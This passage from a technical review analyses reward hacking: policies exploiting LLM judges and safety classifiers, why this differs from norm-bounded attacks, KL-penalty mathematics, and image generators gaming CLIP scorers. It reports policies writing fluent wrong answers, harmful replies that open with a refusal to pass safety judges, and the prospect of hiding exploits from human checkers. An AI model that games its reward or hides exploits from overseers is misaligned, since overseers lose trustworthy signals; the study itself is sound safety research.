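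However, even the best judges did not improve the policies. Averaged over seeds, no policy gained more than 4 points at any evaluation. Wang therefore repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might have failed to improve because the training run was short. The short run does not explain its large losses under the weaker judges, since it kept its accuracy when the answer key was the reward.

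The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent, confident solutions with a mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. Wang classified 220 such answers by their first error, which was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misreading of the problem in 28. The answers that fooled the judge were no longer than the wrong answers it rejected, except for a negligible difference in one pair. If weak judges go by fluency and stronger ones also check the mathematics, this checking would make the stronger judges both more accurate and harder to fool.

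The evidence comes from one task, policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and judges with at most 8 billion that answered without reasoning first. As Wang notes, the 12 pairs share judges and policies, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Twelve pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the judge's AUC from the effect of how far the judge's skill exceeds the policy's. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is about the last few points of accuracy, and the most accurate judge here had an AUC below 0.9, so a tradeoff could still appear among much better judges.

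### Equally accurate judges that train different policies

Accuracy left much of the difference between Wang's judges unexplained. When training the larger policy, the Llama judge and the small Qwen3 judge had AUCs of 0.697 and 0.702, but their final fooled fractions were 0.80 and 0.98. For the smaller policy, two judges with AUCs of about 0.84 had final fooled fractions of 0.82 and 0.67.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. The researchers used a language model with about 120 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges were distilled, meaning they also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with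 GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using each judge as the reward. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Reward hacking, by the gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with a grading guide for each prompt | 89.72 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | no |
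| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.99 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | no |

Agreement did not predict which judges a policy would exploit. Of the two reasoning judges with agreement near 86, one was exploited and the other was not, and the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed reward hacking.

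The distilled judges were not safe rewards either. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and found that they consistently got high scores from the gold judge without doing what users had asked. The policy also scored very well on a public benchmark with a different model as judge. The distilled judge had probably learned some of the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that agreement doesn't determine what a policy learns, but it doesn't show that distillation prevents reward hacking. Gold scores can be misleading in the same way in any experiment where a model supplies them, including those of Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues.

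The same judge can also have different effects depending on how developers turn its output into a reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In some runs, the reward was 1 minus this probability. In others, it was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The judge was equally accurate in both cases. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the responses to measure how much harm remained.

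Lee and colleagues were most concerned about harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence, because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would never check them. They measured these confident misses both as a share of all responses to harmful prompts and as a share of the harmful responses only.

With the probability as the reward, confident misses fell as a share of all responses in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But they rose as a share of harmful responses in nine of the 11. In one run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, while the share of them that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. Confident misses therefore fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses. Training had removed a larger proportion of the harmful responses that Jev could detect than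 of those it missed. Because a judge can miss a growing share of bad responses while the policy improves, a rise in that share is not enough to establish reward hacking.

With the all-or-nothing reward, confident misses rose from 2.41% to 3.93% of all responses in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. This happened in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. Standard testing would not have revealed the rise, because both policies still became more resistant to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

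Lee and colleagues also trained two policies on WildGuard, an open safety classifier. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.763 on human-labelled responses, almost the same as Jev's 0.768. Confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses in one run according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, and rose, but not significantly, in the other. They stayed flat in both runs according to Qwen3Guard's labels. Most of the responses that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for, and Qwen3Guard labelled few of these as unsafe.

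The absolute numbers are probably too high. Two people reviewed 200 responses from two Jev runs, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60, and the two reviewers often disagreed. The audit covered only the end of training and none of the WildGuard runs, so it can't confirm the falls or the rises.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

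None of these experiments changed only a judge's use of fakeable features. Researchers could test the effect of that change directly by training three judges from the same base model on the same number of pairs. An ordinary judge would learn from normal preference data, in which better responses also tend to be longer, neater and more confident. A balanced judge would learn from the same pairs, rewritten so that those features are equally common in the better and worse responses. A noisy judge would learn from the normal data with enough labels swapped at random to lower its accuracy to the balanced judge's.

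The researchers would then confirm that adding length or polish to a response changes the balanced judge's score less than the other two judges' scores. They would also need to give the three judges a similar spread of scores on the starting policy's responses. Otherwise one judge might train a better policy only because its scores for those responses were more spread out, which is the effect Razin and colleagues describe.

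The researchers would use each judge to train copies of the same policy with several random seeds, then compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps could make a judge look safer only because its policy had changed less. The gold reward should be an answer key where one exists and, for open-ended tasks, human votes like those Frick and colleagues collected on the website Chatbot Arena for policies trained on nine reward models.

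If the tradeoff explains the problem, the ordinary judge should be more accurate than the balanced one on normal data but train a worse policy once the KL divergence is large. At a small KL divergence, it might still train the better policy because the features it relies on would still correlate with quality. The noisy judge would show whether lower accuracy alone produces the benefit. If its policy did as well as the balanced judge's, removing fakeable features would not explain the improvement.

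## Whether a policy in training behaves like a norm-bounded attacker

Researchers who describe reward hacking as an adversarial attack usually mean the kind of attack used in image classification, which makes the worst small change to a single input. A policy in training also raises a network's score, but by changing which responses the policy tends to write. If these two processes are very different, a judge's robust accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues may not apply to training.

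### Two optimization problems

A norm-bounded attack on a judge looks for the highest score close to one response:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; r(x,\,y+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response written as a list of numbers, such as its embeddings, and $\delta$ an alteration no larger than $\varepsilon$. Training with a KL penalty looks for the best policy instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

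| | Norm-bounded attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Searches over | alterations of one input | probability distributions over all responses |
| Holds fixed | the true label | nothing |
| Limit | the size of every alteration | an average change in log-probability, or no limit |
| Knows about the judge | usually its gradients | usually only its scores for sampled responses |
| Needs to find | one bad alteration for each input | a habit that earns reward on many prompts |

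The norm bound is meant to keep the true label fixed, so a network that changes its answer under attack has made an error. A policy in training has no such bound and can raise its score by solving the problem, in which case the judge is right to score it higher. Since a higher score doesn't prove that the judge made an error, experiments on reward hacking need a gold reward to check whether the policy's answers improved.

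The attacker also has much more information than the policy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and at every step PGD computes how changing each one would affect the network's output. GRPO gets one number for a whole response. Gleave and McLean's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, distinguishes attackers who have only a general idea of how a system works from those who can query it and those who have its weights. A policy usually has the equivalent of query access. The essay adds that the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters.

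PGD can compute a new alteration for every image, while a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A strange string that fools the judge on one prompt adds almost nothing to the average reward, so training favours tricks that work on many prompts, like the opening brace that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier. Such tricks can be very effective. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the trained opponents beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, without playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and win with it unaided, and it also worked against other superhuman programs. Needing a trick that works on many prompts rules out many of the errors PGD could use, but the ones that remain do the most damage.

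The effect of a reward error on training also depends on its direction, whereas a classifier's robust accuracy falls whether an attack turns a dog into a cat or a cat into a dog. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find that policy-gradient training generally does not make a response more common if its reward is below the starting policy's average, so a mistakenly low reward usually does no harm. The exception is when the response deserves the highest reward, which fits the loss Huang and colleagues saw when fixed rules rejected correct answers.

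Some mistakenly low rewards even speed up training. If the starting policy writes mediocre responses more often than excellent ones, an accurate reward can draw it towards the mediocre ones and hold it there for a long time. A judge that underrates the mediocre responses can shorten this delay. A test that counts every error equally will miss the difference between helpful and harmful errors.

### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

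The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the result. To see why, take a single prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

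Substituting this into the objective, the terms containing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy has no effect on $Z$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Now suppose that the judge has a false-positive region, meaning a set of bad responses that it scores too highly. The starting policy writes a response from this region once in a million attempts, and the judge scores these responses higher than all others by an amount $\Delta$. If the other responses all have about the same score, the region's probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

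$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

| Reward advantage of the region | Its share of the optimal policy's responses | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 15β | 77% | 10.0 nats |
| 20β | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

The change from almost harmless to almost total failure happens over a narrow range, and a developer can cross that range by lowering β, without changing the judge. If the region scores 0.2 higher than the rest, its advantage is 10β when β is 0.02 and 20β when β is 0.01. Tamber and colleagues used both values of β.

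The table also shows how different a KL penalty is from a norm bound. A norm bound limits every alteration, while KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a few responses vastly more common while barely raising it. At 10β, the region becomes about 22,000 times as likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n selection as $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. Choosing the better of two responses therefore also gives 0.19 nats, but it can at most double any response's probability.

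Training programs also average the penalty over prompts. A policy that diverged by 13.8 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others would have an average divergence of only 0.14 nats, even though it would fail almost completely on the prompts where it diverged.

A KL penalty strongly discourages text that the starting policy would almost never write. For example, a string of 100 random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, has a log-probability of about −1,082. It would need a reward advantage of roughly 1,082β to become common, or about 11 points with β at 0.01, whereas a fluent answer with a mistake in it may need hardly any.

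Scrambling a few words can therefore make a response very improbable under the policy while keeping it close to the original by an attacker's distance measure. A completely different answer can be quite probable even though it is far from the original. Small alterations overlap with the responses a policy can easily come to write, but neither set contains the other.

### From the optimum to an actual run

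No training method reaches the optimal policy directly. Best-of-1000 selection, for instance, can pick a response from the one-in-a-million region only if the 1,000 samples include one, which happens about 0.1% of the time, however highly the judge scores the region. If no two responses have the same score, this selection has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, about 30 times that of the optimal policy at 10β. Yet that policy produces responses from the region more than 20 times as often.

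Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of scores, so it increases KL divergence even when score differences are trivial. The penalized optimum responds mainly to large differences. Two policies with equal KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to a judge's errors.

Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a local search around the starting policy because it draws every sample from that policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy left by the previous step. In their PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change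 can alter behavior substantially.

Gao and colleagues also found little sign that the penalty steered policies away from the judge's errors. At a given KL divergence, runs with different penalty weights had the same gold reward, but the judge gave higher scores to runs with a penalty. Adding the penalty worked like stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The experiments used GPT-3 models, with a larger reward model providing the gold reward.

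Reinforcement learning builds on its own changes, so it can reach responses that best-of-n would almost never find. Suppose the one-in-a-million responses combine three habits, each of which appears independently in one response in 100. If each habit raises the score by itself, a few hundred samples are likely to include all three separately, and training can make each of them common. The combination then becomes common too, even if the starting policy never produced it. If only the full combination raises the score, training can't favor the habits until a sample contains all three, and a million samples from the starting policy would still miss the combination 37% of the time.

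Shang and colleagues prove a result about errors on rare responses that holds even if nothing depends on the luck of sampling. They compare two training runs from the same start, one using the judge's reward and one using the gold reward. The two rewards differ only on a set of responses with a total starting probability of $p_0$. In slightly different notation, their Proposition 2 states that if

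$$p_0\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{D\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

then the two policies stay within $\gamma$ of each other until at least time $T$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. $D$ is the judge's largest error, and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a response. Time is continuous in the proof, but it corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Solving for the time gives

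$$T\;\le\;\frac{1}{10B^2}\,\log\frac{2\gamma}{D\,p_0}$$

The guaranteed safe period therefore grows only logarithmically as errors become rarer. With $B = 1$, $D = 2$ (its maximum) and $\gamma = 0.01$, the period is 0.92 units of time for errors with a starting probability of one in a million. For errors with a starting probability of one in a trillion, which are a million times rarer, it is 2.3 units, only two and a half times as long.

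A policy's gradient weights each response by its probability, so rare errors have little influence even when the gradient is computed over every possible response, as the proof assumes. The logarithm appears because the proof has to allow for the rare set's probability growing exponentially. This can happen when rare responses share features with common ones that training is reinforcing, because updates that make the common responses more likely then do the same for the rare ones.

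If no responses share features, growth is much slower. A one-in-a-million response with a reward 1 point above all the others would take at least about half a million units of time to become common. The guaranteed safe period is thus a minimum, and the true one may be far longer.

This is compatible with a region making up 99.8% of the optimal policy's responses. The optimal policy is where unlimited training with a KL penalty would end, while the proposition covers the early part of a run without that penalty. A region can therefore make up most of the optimal policy's responses and have no visible effect on a run of ordinary length. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy with fixed features, so its numbers do not give a safe number of training steps for a real language model.

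The proposition also requires the judge to be right about everything outside the rare set. A judge that overrates scrambled text may meet this condition, because an ordinary policy seldom writes any, but a judge that overrates length or a confident tone does not, because it misjudges responses that are common from the start. Training is therefore most protected against the errors that text-editing attacks tend to find, and least protected against those that might contribute to a judge's accuracy.

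### A tradeoff without a norm bound

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is about small changes, but its proof requires only an attack that makes one label's weak features look like the other's and leaves the strong feature $x_1$ unchanged. A policy could do the same by writing bad responses that are as long, polished and confident as good ones, no matter how much text it had to change.

One difference is that a policy gains no reward by making good responses look bad, so the bound has to be recalculated for an attack that disguises only the bad ones. Suppose, as before, that $x_1$ is right 95% of the time and that a judge has 99% clean accuracy. Suppose also that half of the ordinary responses are good.

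A disguised bad response on which $x_1$ is right looks exactly like a good response on which $x_1$ is wrong. Such good responses make up 2.5% of ordinary data. The judge's errors amount to at most 1% of ordinary data, so it can reject at most 40% of them, and it must treat the disguised responses in the same way. These account for 95% of all disguised bad responses. The other 5% look like typical good responses, and a judge that has used up its errors elsewhere accepts them all. It therefore rejects at most 38% of the disguised responses. In general, for a judge with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$,

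$$\text{share of disguised bad responses rejected}\;\le\;\frac{2p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is now the accuracy of $x_1$. At 99.9% clean accuracy, the limit falls to 3.8%. A judge that used only $x_1$ would have 95% clean accuracy and reject 95% of the disguised responses.

The conflict between accuracy and safety can therefore exist without a norm bound and with an attack in only one direction. It still requires that the judge can get its last few points of accuracy only from fakeable features, and that the policy changes those features while leaving $x_1$ as it was. Training doesn't guarantee the second condition. If the policy learns to solve the problem, $x_1$ improves and the higher score is deserved. If it learns to fake $x_1$ as well, for example by inventing working that passes a check, a judge restricted to these features has no reliable feature left.

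Gleave and McLean point out that attackers on image classifiers can do more than make small pixel changes. They can also rotate an image, stick a patch on it, or search a collection of real images for ones the network gets wrong. Searching for existing errors is the closest of these to best-of-n selection. In 2023, Gleave and McLean knew of no effective defence against unrestricted attacks outside toy problems, and cited evidence that protection against one kind of change can reduce protection against another. A policy that can write anything has at least as much freedom as these attackers, even though its search is weaker.

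### Whether resistance to attacks carries over to training

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) gives reward hacking as one reason to study robustness, arguing that a more robust judge should be harder to exploit. This is plausible, but a defence against small perturbations might strengthen the judge on inputs that the policy never produces. For example, a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any sequence of words, in which case no policy could produce it.

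In the most relevant experiment, by Bukharin and colleagues, hardened judges resisted hacking for longer in ordinary training. Their attacker was a policy with no limit on how far it could move from an existing text. The result supports treating training as an attack, but it does not show that resistance to norm-bounded attacks would help.

Tamber and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary perturbations. Policies trained with their hardened judges were modestly better, even though strong attacks still succeeded against those judges most of the time. A judge with low robust accuracy can therefore still be useful as a reward. Hardening may have helped by making the judge's scores more regular overall, or by correcting the particular errors that the policies would have found. Comparing the policies' overall quality cannot separate these explanations.

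In Huang and colleagues' tests, xVerify resisted both the fixed attacks and the policy, but which of the two weaker verifiers looked safer depended on the attack. Broad resistance to attacks may well predict safety in training, but when all the judges are partly vulnerable, the result depends on which weakness the policy finds.

Fixed attacks can also miss the errors that a policy exploits in training. In Wang's runs, hacking mostly consisted of fluent wrong answers, which no test based on typing errors or stray symbols would detect. The runs had no KL penalty, so the policies probably stayed fluent because they rarely sampled anything else.

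### The reply that only the final policy matters

Critics of Gleave and McLean's essay question whether a judge needs to be robust, because developers use the judge to produce a policy and release only the policy. If the policy ends up behaving well, it doesn't matter that some other input would have fooled the judge. The judge only has to score the current policy's responses correctly, and only until developers next update the judge.

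On this account, human feedback corrects hacking as long as people keep labelling new responses. When the policy learns to produce bad responses that the judge scores highly, those responses appear in the next batch of comparisons, people mark them down, and the updated judge stops rewarding them. A fragile judge therefore needs more human labels than a robust one, but it can still train a good policy. Critics add that this kind of training already works well in practice, and that larger models seem to need fewer labels. Developers have trained models this way since at least *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes updating both the judge and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback.

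The reply also weakens the case for a lasting tradeoff. In the earlier example, relying on polish stopped working once the policy had learned to polish everything. A judge trained on labels for the new responses would be most accurate if it relied on the independent check, which would also make it the safer reward. Accuracy and safety conflict in that example only because the developer measures accuracy on responses from an earlier policy.

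Gleave and McLean accept in the essay that corrections from people can reduce reward hacking, but the policy may exploit the judge faster than people can supply corrections, or it may learn to fool the people too. Methods that use AI systems to help people judge difficult work are meant to keep people from being fooled, but they warn that a response could fool both the people and their AI assistants.

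The number of corrections a developer needs depends on how well the judge generalizes from them. Suppose a policy has 20 independent habits, each of which it can use or leave out. If one correction teaches the judge about a habit wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If the judge has to see every combination, it needs about a million. Critics expect something nearer the lower figure because human feedback has worked so far. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, since KataGo still had the same basic weakness after adversarial training meant to fix it. But a Go program has to withstand an opponent that keeps searching for new ways to win, whereas a developer can stop training a policy once it is good enough.

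The two sides also disagree about what happens after a policy is rewarded for exploiting its judge. The next round of feedback may remove the exploit, in which case the early error only adds labelling work, or the policy may learn to hide the exploit from the people who check its output, in which case the damage lasts. Critics think the second outcome is unlikely, and they are probably right about a policy that only pads its answers, because people can see the padding.

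Gleave and McLean put more hope in training methods that tolerate exploitable judges than in making judges robust, so they are closer to their critics than the dispute suggests. The reply is strongest when people can recognize bad responses and developers update the judge often. It is much weaker for long runs with a frozen judge, like those of Wang and of Huang and colleagues, because the judge's errors stay fixed while the policy optimizes against them.

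## Image generators trained against aesthetic and CLIP scorers

A norm-bounded attacker uses a network's gradients, whereas a language policy usually learns only from scores. This difference can almost disappear with images, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and most image scorers are neural networks. A program can therefore calculate how a slight change to each pixel would change the score, and use this gradient to alter the image itself, as PGD does, or to adjust the weights of the model that generated it.

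Many scorers use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, explain that CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions. An image encoder $\phi$ converts a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder $\psi$ does the same for a text $t$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$r(x,t)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t)\|}$$

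Training raised this score for matching pairs of pictures and captions relative to mismatched pairs. An aesthetic scorer can use the same image encoder, with a linear layer fitted to predict people's ratings from the embedding. Ganz and Elad built one from AVA, a set of more than 250,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 10. The linear layer only computes a weighted sum, so the gradient of the aesthetic score passes through CLIP's encoder, and any weakness in the encoder affects both scores.

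### Raising the score pixel by pixel

The least restricted method changes the pixels directly. It starts from noise or a plain image and repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score, allowing a much larger total change than an ordinary attack does. Tsipras and colleagues observed that the changes look like noise with an ordinary classifier, but add features of the target class that a person can recognize when the classifier was adversarially trained.

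Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, drew a rough starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the target class, and took 60 gradient steps to raise the image's score for that class. The results were recognizable animals and objects. The classifier was only 45% accurate, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so a much less accurate network provided a far more useful gradient. This is the closest image research comes to the pattern the tradeoff predicts for judges.

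Their images also fooled one of the judges in their evaluation, the Inception Score, which rates generated images using another classifier's predictions. Their ImageNet samples scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, and so probably produce the very confident predictions that raise the Inception Score.

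A robust feature can still be the wrong one for the task. One adversarially trained classifier, which had learned to distinguish horses from zebras, appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not work properly. A small perturbation cannot remove a blue sky, but a generator can easily paint one behind any animal. Adversarial training against small changes discourages reliance on features that small changes can fake, but not on those that a generator can fake with large changes, which are the visual equivalent of length or polish in text.

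Ganz and Elad made the same comparison with CLIP. They fine-tuned its image encoder on slightly altered images, with a limit equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 1/255. They then tried both encoders in CLIPDraw, a program that draws by adjusting curves to raise the CLIP score. CLIPDraw normally scores several randomly transformed copies of a drawing at once, so that a change has to raise the score from more than one view. Ganz and Elad ran it with and without these copies on 100 prompts:

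| | Standard CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Single view: preferred by an aesthetic scorer | 22% | 78% |
| Single view: matched to the right prompt by another CLIP model | 1% | 32% |
| Transformed copies: preferred by an aesthetic scorer | 34% | 66% |
| Transformed copies: matched to the right prompt by another CLIP model | 70% | 72% |

With a single view, the standard encoder's drawings were matched to their prompts no more often than chance. Using transformed copies removed most of the difference between the two encoders on this measure, although a second CLIP model still matched 52% of the robust encoder's drawings and 31% of the standard encoder's. All these ratings came from versions of CLIP, so they don't establish that people would prefer the robust encoder's drawings.

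In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a grey image and changed it to bring its embedding closer to that of a chosen picture. The result was noise with a standard CLIP encoder and a recognizable version of the picture with a robust one.

### Recognizable images from an ordinary scorer

These results suggest that an ordinary scorer's gradient cannot lead to a meaningful image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced coherent images from standard CLIP encoders without any adversarial training. They changed the search instead, writing the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

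$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{s}\text{resize}_{224}(P_s)\Big)$$

Each layer $P_s$ is an image of $s$ by $s$ pixels, where $s$ ranges from 1 to 224. The program stretches each layer to the full size of 224 by 224 and adjusts all the layers at once. The tanh function keeps the final pixel values within the valid range.

This change favours broad patterns over noise. Changing one pixel of a coarse layer shifts a whole block of the final image, so that pixel's gradient is roughly the sum of the gradients across the block, which is large mainly when they have the same sign. The one-pixel layer covers all 50,176 positions in the image. If the gradients at those positions are equal in size, their sum is 50,176 times as large as one of them when they all have the same sign, but typically only about 224 times as large when their signs are random.

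Fort and Whitaker also randomly shifted the image and added noise to it at each of 100 steps, and usually averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. When they raised the score without any of these measures, they got noise. Using random changes and several models together gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. They could also reconstruct a picture's main content and style from its embedding, while Croce and colleagues had got only noise when they tried this with standard CLIP.

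The evidence is a set of example images without human ratings. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Still, the examples show that adversarial training is not strictly necessary. Whether optimization produces noise depends on the search as well as the scorer, just as a language policy's exposure to a judge's errors depends on which responses it can reach. Robust encoders can also need help from the search. Ganz and Elad used random crops when generating images directly from pixels, and *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) argues that needing such help suggests the gradients alone are not informative enough to produce realistic images.

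The restricted search still found one exploit. CLIP can give a high score to a picture that contains the words of the prompt, so Fort and Whitaker penalized similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the method from spelling out what it was supposed to depict. This exploit fits the first view of judges better than noise does. In ordinary captioned images, a sign or label often names what the picture shows, so responding to written words probably makes CLIP more accurate. A generator can add the words without the object, and making CLIP robust to small pixel changes would not prevent this.

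### Accuracy says little about gradients

Pixel ascent can exploit a weakness that need not involve any tradeoff. A scorer's accuracy depends on its scores for the test images, while an optimizer follows the slope of the score around an image. Suppose a scorer adds the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,u)$ to its score, where $u$ is the value of one pixel. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.001, too little to affect most rankings, but it changes the slope by up to 10, so an optimizer could follow the ripple instead of the underlying trend. Removing the ripple would make the scorer safer to optimize with almost no effect on its accuracy, whereas removing the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem lowers accuracy.

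Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. They tested whether better gradients help a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing noise over many steps. At each step, a classifier's gradient can push the picture towards a requested class. They generated 200 pairs of images, using the same diffusion model, class and random seed within each pair. An ordinary classifier guided one image, and an adversarially trained classifier of the same design guided the other.

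People judged which of two images was more realistic and closer to its description. Leaving out answers of no preference, the majority favoured the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%, and neither image had a majority in the rest. The gap was smaller across individual answers, with 40.4% favouring the robust classifier's image and 32.4% the ordinary classifier's. FID improved slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85, while a measure of image variety fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

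This is the best evidence from human judgments that a robust network guides a generator better. However, Kawar and colleagues used the guidance strength that worked best for each classifier, and it was twice as high for the robust one. Stronger guidance generally makes images more typical of their class and less varied, so it may account for some of the preference. The classifier also changed only the images being generated, not the generator's weights, so the generator could not learn to exploit the classifier on one image and repeat this on the next, as a policy can in training.

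### Fine-tuning the generator through its scorer

In 2023, researchers introduced several ways to train diffusion models against a scorer. DDPO belongs to the same family as PPO and needs only a score for each finished image. DRaFT and AlignProp also use the scorer's gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $x$ for the finished image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

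The first factor is the gradient that PGD uses to attack a network. The second converts the desired change in the image into a change in the weights. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) explains that DRaFT calculates gradients only through the last few denoising steps, while AlignProp randomly varies the number of steps.

Like a language model policy, the generator has to use the same weights for every prompt, but the scorer's gradient still gives a direction of change for every pixel. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) lists DRaFT among the methods that suffer from reward hacking.

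Kim and Sim treat this hacking as an adversarial attack. They argue that a scorer is least reliable where its score changes sharply with small changes to the image. Making the scorer itself robust would be impractical, in their view, because it would need a more expressive model and more labelled data. They keep the scorer as it is and train on the lowest score near each image:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

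An image then earns a high reward only if its close neighbours also score well. Finding the true minimum would be slow, so the method takes a single step from the image in the direction that lowers the score fastest. A second version makes a similar step in the generator's weights. Kim and Sim used HPSv2, a scorer trained on human preferences, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then evaluated the images with HPSv2.1 and with two other preference scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, which had no part in the training:

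| | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT with the raw score | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT with altered images | 27.30 | 20.82 | 0.182 |
| DRaFT with altered weights | 27.83 | 20.78 | 0.157 |
| DRaFT with both | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |

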